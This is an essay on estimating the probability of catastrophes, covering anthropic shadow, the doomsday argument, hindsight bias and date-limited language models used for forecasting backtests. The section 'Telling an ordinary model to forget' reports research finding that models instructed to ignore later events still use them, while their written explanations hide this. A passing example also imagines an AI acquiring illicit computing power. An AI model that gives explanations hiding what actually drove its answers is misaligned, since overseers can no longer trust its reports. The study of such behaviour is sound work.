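People can only observe a history in which humanity survived. This is an example of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers must exist to make observations. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this effect leads scientists to underestimate the worst natural hazards.

Their simplest model concerns one possible disaster. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a certain period, and suppose the inhabitants survive an eruption 10% of the time. On 500 planets nothing happens. Of the 500 that have an eruption, only 50 still have inhabitants afterwards. Among the 550 inhabited planets, then, 50 have an eruption in their past, which is 9.1%. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the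 true chance exceeds the survivors' figure by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

"Anthropic Shadow" argues that our own survival biases estimates of hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors and that scientists assess mainly from records on Earth, including asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. According to the paper, the absence of such a crater is therefore little evidence of how often such asteroids strike. The bias is smaller when evidence comes from beyond Earth, as when astronomers study nearby stars to estimate the chance of a disastrous encounter with one.

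The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the whole idea in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it is being applied to the wrong question. The arithmetic shows how few eruptions survivors should expect in their past if they already know the true rate, whereas a geologist knows how many eruptions there were and wants to find the rate. She also knows that life survived, which is further evidence.

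Suppose the record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, and life survived both. An analyst compares a true rate of 1 eruption in 2 periods with a true rate of 1 in 11, and assumes that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

- Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more likely at the lower rate.
- Among worlds that survive, exactly two eruptions are about 15 times more likely at the higher rate.
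- Dividing 79,000 by 15 gives odds of roughly 5,200 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

She would get the same odds for a coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses, if she compared a fair coin with one that lands heads 1 time in 11, so the danger of extinction does not affect the result. According to Thomas, people who find an anthropic shadow use the factor of 15 and forget the factor of 79,000. This is base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

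A defender of the anthropic shadow can object that the geologist cannot use the 79,000 figure as evidence, because she could not have observed anything but survival. Thomas answers by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have discovered that Earth was dead, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. If the two share everything they know, the only remaining difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so they should agree on how rare fatal eruptions are.

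The usual analogy for a selection effect is a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with it learns nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas points out that this depends on how she got the net. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small ones. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact cannot determine whether she has learned anything about them.

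Thomas makes a similar criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who worried that a species might need a long time before it can study its own past. If humans needed all of their 200,000 years, any human scientist would find a record of survival at least that long. In that extreme case, their correction for the selection effect removes all the evidence about the extinction rate. But the correction takes it as given that humans lasted long enough to become scientists, which is unlikely if extinction is common. Once Thomas includes that fact, the odds return to a million to one.

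An online post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concluded that the simple approach is probably sound, although its author said there was a high chance they had missed something.

An observed frequency of zero is usually too low as an estimate, because an outcome can be possible without having occurred yet. For example, a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row probably has some small chance of landing heads.

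The same issue arises over the origin of life. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire 2025) treats human existence as old evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that life on Earth is no evidence of how easily life begins, because we would find ourselves on a living planet either way. Whitmire replies that this gives a known fact a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, the step that led to Glymour's problem. He asks instead how probable the fact was beforehand. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If they were equally likely to have used contraception or not, their child can be 99% sure that they didn't.

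Whitmire reaches a probability of about 91% or more that life begins easily on planets like Earth, but most of that comes from his assumptions. He starts at 50% and assumes that life on Earth was almost certain if life begins easily and had less than a 10% chance if it doesn't. He also treats Earth as if someone had picked it out before it had life, and a defender of Carter would object that nobody picked it out in advance.

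### The doomsday argument

Carter and the philosopher John Leslie also developed an argument that humanity will probably end sooner than people think. It starts from something everyone knows, that a certain number of people were born before them.

Suppose a woman is roughly the 100 billionth human being. She compares a short future, in which 200 billion people ever live, with a long one, in which 200 trillion do. If she reasons as though she were equally likely to be any of them, the probability of her exact birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 in favour of the short future. If her credence in the short future was 1% before she considered her birth rank, it should now be 91%.

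This enormous update is driven by an argument. She has learned nothing about viruses, weapons or volcanoes, and could have made the calculation at any time in her adult life. Yet the same reasoning is plainly right for marbles. Whitmire describes two urns, one with marbles numbered 1 to 10 and the other with marbles numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone who chooses an urn by coin toss and draws number 7 should be 99.999% sure that it came from the urn with ten marbles.

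One reply to the doomsday argument is that a person is also more likely to exist if more people exist, which philosophers call the *self-indication assumption*. The long future contains 1,000 times as many people, so her existence favours it by a factor of 1,000, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument. Whitmire notes that the assumption is controversial. Applied consistently, it favours any theory of the universe with a trillion times more people by a factor of a trillion, even before anyone has made any astronomical observations.

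*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) answers the doomsday argument with the principle that people should usually match their credences to the chances they know. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world will contain 10 people or 100, and Jacob will exist in either case. If he imagines not knowing who he is and gives each outcome 50%, then learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller world by a factor of 10. But he would then have to reject the coin's known 50% chance merely because the coin affects the number of people. Thomas instead recommends that Jacob give each outcome 50% once he knows who he is, and worry less about what he should think in the strange condition of not knowing.

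People also disagree about whom to count, which is known as the *reference class problem*. The woman might include only modern humans, or add earlier human species or whatever beings may replace us, and each choice changes her place in the order. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) address this problem in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, in work on life elsewhere in the universe. They condition on all the evidence a reasoner has, while allowing that it could have been different, and report that the choice of class makes no substantive difference if the class is large enough.

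These replies may not defeat every related argument. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) considers one that starts from how unlikely it seems that we are among the most important people who will ever live. If humanity has a long future, people living at this apparently critical time would be among the most important, so the argument favours a short future. Mogensen holds that this version avoids the crucial flaw in Carter and Leslie's argument, but he thinks one can still resist its conclusion.

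A forecaster who accepts the doomsday argument should apply it only once. Her place in the order of births will be the same next year, so the argument will give her no reason to raise her estimate of extinction risk again.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster *if the calculation is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the argument for the estimate is sound. Then:

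P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Estimating the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even though lives depend on it, hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.

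Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
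- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Someone who is 99% sure of each must still allow about a 3% chance that at least one has failed.

The correction matters most for extreme figures. It might barely change an estimate of 10%, moving it to 10.001%, but it pulls very high estimates down. For example, if an argument makes doom 99.9% likely when sound, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case doom would be 20% likely, the overall probability is about 92%.

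The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument fails. A flaw in an argument for safety does not establish that there is danger, so the forecaster has to estimate this risk from whatever else she knows. If she puts it at 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 1,000, her final answer stays at about one in a billion. She cannot use the formula to choose the right estimate, but she can use it to see that her answer depends on it.

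Ord and colleagues consider the objection that no argument is ever perfectly safe, so the extra risk can never disappear. They answer that a second, independent argument can shrink it. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk in the example drops to about 2 in a billion. The difficulty, again, is that the arguments may not be independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a mistake, the risk is about 1 in 10 million.

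They also apply the reasoning to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original one in a billion should stand, a 10% chance that one in a million is right gives an overall figure of about one in ten million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned a probability of less than 10^−40 in a talk about collider safety. The same reasoning makes that figure hard to take literally.

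### Longer lists and longer chains

A forecaster can also change her estimate by describing the same danger in more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with *support theory*, in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

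support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Breaking a description into named parts, which psychologists call *unpacking*, tends to increase the total support people see for it, because the names remind them of cases they had overlooked or make those cases easier to imagine.

Suppose a planner is estimating the chance that most of the world's harvest will fail this century. She gives "failure from any cause" a support of 4 and "no failure" a support of 96, so her estimate is 4%. A colleague asks her to consider separately an eruption, a nuclear war, crop disease, drought and anything else. She has known about all of them for years, but she now gives them supports of 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which total 7, and her estimate rises to 7/103, or 6.8%. Next, he asks her to list ways harvests might hold up, such as resistant crops, irrigation and planting in new regions. This raises her support for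 "no failure" to 130, and her estimate falls to 7/137, or 5.1%.

She could have named every item if someone had asked, so this is not awareness growth. Her figures for the whole and for the parts disagree, so at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. She may have forgotten drought when she said 4%, or she may have given each named danger slightly too high a probability because the list drew her attention to it. Researchers who survey forecasters face the same problem when they choose the format of a question.

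*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI is its failure to identify the possible catastrophes, partly because people infer future dangers only from past ones. It proposes generating and refining scenarios systematically. Listing more scenarios could correct a real omission, but support theory gives a reason to expect the estimate to rise even if the new scenarios add no information. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post on forecasting, warns that most stories about disasters are too specific to be probable. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, although it may make the story more convincing.

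Splitting an argument into stages usually lowers the estimated probability of the outcome. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened. The product is 33%. If she then divides each step in two, she would have to give each of the ten about 89% to keep the same product. If she keeps using 80% as her figure for "likely", the product falls to 11%, even though she has changed only the number of steps.

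Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also give the wrong answer when the stages are connected. Suppose a town has two flood pumps, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a storm. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail in 1% of storms. But water that floods one pump may well flood the other. If the second fails in 60% of the storms that stop the first, both fail in 6% of storms.

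A chain may also describe only one route to the disaster. The planner may show that a fungus is unlikely to spread between continents, but drought could still ruin the harvest. A list of things that might prevent a disaster can also keep getting longer. Robins calculated his inside view on AI doom from such a list, and one more item with a 10% chance of averting doom would have cut that inside view from 42% to 38%.

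A forecaster comparing estimates from two dates should therefore break the question down in the same way both times.

### Whether an unprecedented catastrophe has a single probability

All these calculations assume there is a reasonable figure to aim at. A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, denies this for some risks. It calls a probability *canonical* if reasonable scientific frameworks all arrive at about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid striking the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has seen it happen, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and new observations bring their estimates closer together. The essay argues that the chance of AI destroying humanity is not canonical, because people disagree about the causal model itself.

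The central claim is that evidence does little to favor either of two rival models if both predict it equally well. Suppose one person thinks AI development will end in disaster, another thinks institutions will keep it safe, and both expected everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so they keep the opinions they started with. Averaging over many models does not solve the problem, because the framework a person starts from also determines which group of models seems simple and deserves more weight.

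New events may even widen the disagreement between two forecasters. If an AI system discovers many unknown security flaws in software, one forecaster may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it. The other may expect the shock to lead to regulation before anything worse happens. The first forecaster's risk estimate then rises and the second's falls, although both have updated correctly on the same observation.

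The essay also raises a problem with defining an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some writers do. No finite stretch of history can establish that a loss is permanent, because recovery might come later. Any workable test must therefore misclassify some possible futures, and two people who choose different tests are estimating the probabilities of different events. This problem does not arise for a definition with a fixed time limit, such as the death of a tenth of humanity before 2100.

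There can be evidence about an event that has never happened. Inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever struck could work out from physics what a large one would do. The essay accepts this because the physics is not in dispute. But the dispute over AI rests partly on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can test separately, and it is unclear why no such test would favour one model over the other.

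The essay goes too far in suggesting that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change the disagreement. If the pessimist's model implies a hazard of 1% a year and the optimist's implies 0.1%, a thousand safe years favour the optimist by about 8,500 to 1. The claim holds only if the pessimist expects no danger until some later threshold, so that both models predict the safe years equally well. Real disagreements may or may not have this form, so each pair of models has to be checked.

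*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argued that AI differs from more familiar risks only in degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) likewise describe deep uncertainty across the field, since any cause of human extinction would be either historically very improbable or without precedent.

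The two positions are easier to reconcile in practice than in theory. A forecaster can report a range of probabilities and say which causal model produces each end of it. If one model gives 1% and another 20%, and a precaution is justified at anything above 0.5%, she can recommend it without choosing between them. If the precaution is justified only above 10%, her recommendation depends on which model she accepts.

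To make progress on that crux, the essay recommends that rivals agree in advance on an observable event that would have to precede the catastrophe, and on which way each would revise their estimate if it happened. Its examples include an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing power, and sustained human-to-human transmission of a new virus. Even if both rivals accept that the event is a necessary step, one might treat it as a sign of doom and the other as a useful warning. If each also records a probability that the event will happen within five years, its absence will also be evidence for one model over the other.

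## Whether people can reconstruct an earlier state of knowledge

Unlike rivals who write down their predictions in advance, a forecaster who revised an estimate last year and kept no notes has to rely on memory. To apply the counterfactual test, she has to imagine how she would have judged a new argument before she heard the news that came with it. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1970s and have mostly found that people do them badly because of hindsight bias, in which knowing what happened makes it seem more predictable than it was.

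### Judging a past event without using its outcome

The best-known experiments are those the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave one outcome as the true one, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four received a false report. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

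Students who read a report that an outcome had happened rated it 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who read no report. Their estimate was higher in all 24 comparisons, whether the report was true or false. For the British victory, it was 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who read no report. A report roughly doubled the odds students gave the outcome.

The reports also changed which facts seemed important. In the passage about the war, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version of the experiment, students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. An argument about a risk is largely a judgement about which facts matter, so someone who already knows the news may find an argument more convincing than she would have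 before.

A higher estimate after the event isn't always a mistake, because people can learn something about the causes of an outcome from the fact that it happened. Fischhoff therefore gave 80 other students the same reports and asked them to answer as they would have if they had *not* known what happened. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know, so the instruction removed at most a small part of the effect. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had seen no report. Those who had read a report overstated the probability the others gave the reported outcome by 8.7 points.

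### Remembering one's own forecasts

A forecaster might hope to reconstruct her own past opinions more accurately than imaginary ones. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memory of their own forecasts, using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before each trip, Israeli students gave probabilities for 15 possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some time after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to fill in the questionnaire again with their original probabilities, reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

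Of the students whose answers leaned one way or the other, about three-quarters tended to remember assigning higher probabilities than they actually did to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. The opposite tendency, to remember assigning too low a probability to events that had not happened, was much weaker, at 57%.

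Students' memories of their earlier estimates could be far off. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical answers, and these lines imply that a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61% if she thought it had happened and about 20% if she thought it had not. The lines are rough because some of the points they were fitted to rest on very few answers.

Misremembering in this way hides past surprises. As far as the students knew, 10% of the events they had given no chance happened, but they remembered giving a probability below 30% to very few of the events that happened. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine someone who gave an event a 30% chance, later remembers giving it 50%, and resolves to be better prepared for events with a 50% chance. She will be surprised again when another event she gives a 30% chance happens.

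Making a prediction did little to reduce the bias in the students' memories. Another group, who had made no predictions and had to reconstruct what they would have said, showed nearly the same bias. The comparison is inexact because Fischhoff and Beyth had to judge this group's reconstructions against the other students' typical predictions.

In these experiments people knew the outcome, or thought they did. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* suggests that people may also misremember forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown, such as forecasts about a catastrophe this century. It describes a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people's memories of their earlier estimates shifted when they learned the correct values for the things they had judged, and also when they learned the values for other things of the same kind. A volcanologist who reads about an eruption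 elsewhere may likewise misremember what she used to think about her own volcano.

### The size of the bias

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and giving it a higher probability. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher figure than about 65% of those who don't. The two results agree fairly well, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Both meta-analyses also found larger effects for "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities,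 so the average for real events, which are closer to the subject of a risk estimate, is probably somewhat smaller.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students had to ignore what they knew, have given conflicting results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication, but its summary is worded almost identically to that of Seda and colleagues, so both may describe the same data. The bias is well established on average, but nobody can use these figures to correct one person's memory by subtracting a fixed number of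 points.

### What reduces it

To reduce hindsight bias, psychologists most often recommend thinking of other ways things could have turned out. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) explain that people who learn an outcome look for a story that makes sense of it, and that the better the story, the more inevitable the outcome seems. Surprising outcomes can also produce the bias, provided people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Roese and Vohs conclude that considering alternative explanations can weaken the bias. But in the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce the bias by various methods did not have smaller effects than the rest, so there is no reliable figure for how much this remedy helps.

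Considering alternatives might even do harm when the event is very unlikely. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that the technique may work simply because people split the difference between the possibilities, or feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle. That helps someone whose memory of an estimate has drifted from 50% to 70%. But if a forecaster used to put a risk at 2% and now thinks she put it at 10%, a pull towards the middle would take her further from her old figure.

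One experiment had more success by asking people to judge the same event twice. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people first gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.9% when told to judge it in hindsight. When later told to judge it as if in foresight, they lowered the average to 49.2%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Making both judgements may have helped people see what the second one required. But the average can be right even if few individuals recover what they would have thought.

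A dated, written record solves part of the problem, because a forecaster who wrote "2%" in January can look it up and correct any error in her memory. The record only helps if she checks it. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, in *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, examined whether scientists are less prone to hindsight bias if they preregister a study, which means recording their hypotheses and plans before they see the results. They found no connection. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the data came from 351 people presenting posters at conferences, and the correlation between preregistering and how expected the results seemed afterwards was −0.01. This was a survey of impressions rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show what would happen if scientists reread their plans before answering.

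A record of an estimate also cannot contain the forecaster's opinion of an argument she had not yet heard. She can partly make up for this by writing down conditional estimates, though this works only for arguments she can anticipate. A volcanologist might note in January that she would raise her estimate from 1% to 2% if the hot springs began to release more sulphur, and to 3% if someone showed that a deep reservoir could explain the ash layers. If both happen by December, she will have her January estimates for each of them alone.

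### "I should have known" and "nobody could have known"

After changing their minds, people often say they already had the evidence they needed, which would make the update argument-driven. The remark only weakly suggests this if people also make it readily after evidence-driven updates, as hindsight bias leads them to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters say it after 90% of argument-driven updates and 60% of evidence-driven ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so someone who thought the two kinds equally likely should raise their probability that the update was argument-driven only from 50% to 60%.

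Roese and Vohs give the example of a doctor whose patient sues her for missing a tumour on an X-ray. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray with an obvious growth, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The first film may really have shown faint traces of the tumour, but the second doctor knows where to look. A fairer test would be to mix that film with many others and show them to doctors who know nothing about the case. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks an argument was obvious in January can show it to people who have not heard the later news and see whether it changes their estimates.

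The opposite claim, that nobody could have known, deserves as much caution. Roese and Vohs note that people want to avoid blame for problems, and a person whose estimate was badly wrong has an interest in calling the cause unforeseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's ratings of how foreseeable an outcome was fell by 12.6 points after they learned it, yet their memories of what they had expected shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome. The same person can therefore overstate how much she expected an event and still insist that it was hard to foresee. To check her claim, one can search for papers and data from before the event that supported the same point. This takes longer than asking her but doesn't depend on how she feels about her mistake.

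### Replacing memory with a dated language model

People who have not heard the news of a famous event are almost impossible to find, so some researchers hope to use language models instead. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a large body of text, and can then answer questions using what that text contained. If the text stops at a certain date, the model's answers should not reflect anything that happened afterwards.

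The commenter on *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* who suggested such models used the Battle of Waterloo as an example. Nobody can sincerely wonder how Europe would have developed if Napoleon had won, because everyone knows that he lost. But researchers could train a model on newspapers printed before the battle, give one copy invented reports of a French victory, and ask it to forecast what would come next.

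The same idea could supply the missing figures in the volcanologist's two-by-two table, which separated her new gas reading from her new argument about old ash samples. A researcher could take a model whose training text ends in January, the date of her first estimate, and proceed as follows:

1. Ask one copy for the chance of an eruption this century, using only terms that were current in January.
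2. Give a second copy the argument as well, rewritten so that it mentions no later fact.
3. Give a third copy the gas reading without the argument.
4. Give a fourth copy both.
5. Repeat all this with different wordings, and with weaker arguments of the same length, to see how far the model moves towards whatever anyone shows it.

The four copies have no memory of one another, so the order of the items cannot affect their answers. The second step is the hardest. Even if the researcher removes every later fact from the argument, she still chose it because later events made it look important. She should therefore also show the model some arguments that people found persuasive in January but have since forgotten. Otherwise, her hindsight affects the result through her choice of arguments.

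The model also needs to interpret the argument as people would have at the time. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. A model trained on text from both periods may confuse the two meanings. *NoLBERT* calls this *lookback bias* and distinguishes it from *lookahead bias*, which arises when a model has been trained on text written after the date in question. The paper's model avoids both because it was trained only on text from 1976 to 1995.

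### The dated models of 2025 and 2026

Much of the work on models trained only on text up to a set date comes from finance, where lookahead bias can make a model trained on later share prices appear to predict them. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text available at each point in time and used them to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. The predictions produced about as much return relative to risk as those from leading models without a date limit. He, Lv and colleagues concluded that lookahead bias was modest for this task, but warned that it depends on the model and the use.

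Those models could represent the meaning of a news story, but the counterfactual test needs one that can respond to an argument. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced models that follow written instructions, including one trained at every stage only on text up to 1999. These models are weaker than undated ones, according to the paper. *DatedGPT* (2026) added twelve models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. With such a series, a researcher could present the same argument to models from successive years and see when it begins to change their responses, although the later models' training text would also include other people's discussions of the argument.

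Some projects use much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on scanned historical documents and mentions another family of models, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Modern text is hard to keep out of the training data. The paper reports that a model other researchers trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", because a label added during scanning got into the training text. That phrase is harmless and easy to spot, but a modern editor's introduction to an old book could do more damage because it may explain how events turned out.

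*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that models lose very little ability when their training text has a date limit. Its models have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion word fragments. In common-sense reasoning and language comprehension, they come close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which have no date limit. But both comparison models are small, and LLaMA-7B dates from 2023. The leading systems of 2026 are far more capable, and following a long argument about a rare catastrophe is harder than answering common-sense questions. If a small model does not respond to such an argument, the argument may be weak, or the model may not have been able to process it.

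### Telling an ordinary model to forget

Instructing a powerful modern model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much cheaper. People have often done this in *backtests*, which test a model's forecasting on events that have already happened. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the instruction works. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had been settled before any model's training text ended, and the rest were settled after every model's training text had ended. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

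They did much better on the questions whose answers they could have read. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because so many texts discuss elections and wars. The same problem may affect a backtest on a widely discussed risk.

The second set of questions might have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered that period, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Its advantage in late 2024 therefore probably came from knowing the answers. The comparison involves only two models, but the difficulty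 of the questions does not easily explain the result.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made little difference once they had the instruction. Among models trained to reason step by step, 98.8% of the written explanations did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067). A reader who checked only the explanations would have thought that the models were no longer using their knowledge of later events. Fischhoff's students also could not set aside what they knew when he asked them to, although the two experiments measured different things and the causes may well differ.

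A safer backtest uses only events that happened after a model's training text ended, but the date a developer gives for this may be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that gave information about Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting on 15 November 2023 after testers suggested that its knowledge ran until that month. The meeting had become public only a week beforehand, after the developer's stated cutoff. The paper estimates that a model's real cutoff may be up to a few months later than the stated one. It suggests using the model's release date as the limit instead, though this can fail if the developer later adds new information to the model's standing instructions.

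### Which figures each method can supply

A dated document is a far better source for the original estimate than any recollection, and no model is needed to recover it. If the forecaster also kept her calculations, she can use them to work out the two counterfactual figures, as one can with Robins's published estimates of AI risk. Hindsight does not affect the arithmetic, but it can still affect which old assumptions she changes.

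If she relied on intuition, the best substitute is a group of people who know the subject but have not heard the news. Half can read the argument and the other half something else, as in Fischhoff's experiments. This is practical for an obscure volcano, but not for a pandemic that nearly everyone has heard about. Her own reconstruction is still worth writing down, preferably as a range, but a difference of a few percentage points is no larger than the errors in these experiments. For a risk she puts at 1% or 2%, such an error could be larger than the whole revision.

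A dated model can test whether an argument was strong without the later facts, within the limits of its ability to follow the argument. It cannot show what a particular forecaster would have thought, or whether she would have come across the argument. Researchers could test how far to trust such a model on questions that have since been settled. They could give it arguments published before each outcome was known and check whether the sound ones improve its forecasts more than the unsound ones do. An undated model told to forget later events shouldn't replace it, because its explanations can depend on those events even when they show no sign of it.

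## Tournaments in which forecasters exchanged arguments

The organisers of a forecasting tournament record each estimate when the forecaster makes it, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. If they show her other people's arguments between estimates, they can see how far her estimate moves. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has run two such exercises on long-run risks. In both, people argued for weeks or months and hardly changed their minds.

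### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the Institute's research director, who describes four stages:

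1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made final changes.

Participants also wrote down their reasons at every stage. They voted for the teammates whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers set aside more money to reward accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030.

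Paying forecasters for accuracy is impractical when the questions are about 2100, so for the long-run questions the organisers also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded them for coming close. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions. People who tried to match superforecasters did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The method only works if the group to be matched is well informed, which is hard to check for events a lifetime away. The Institute's main published figures are participants' own beliefs, given without any such reward.

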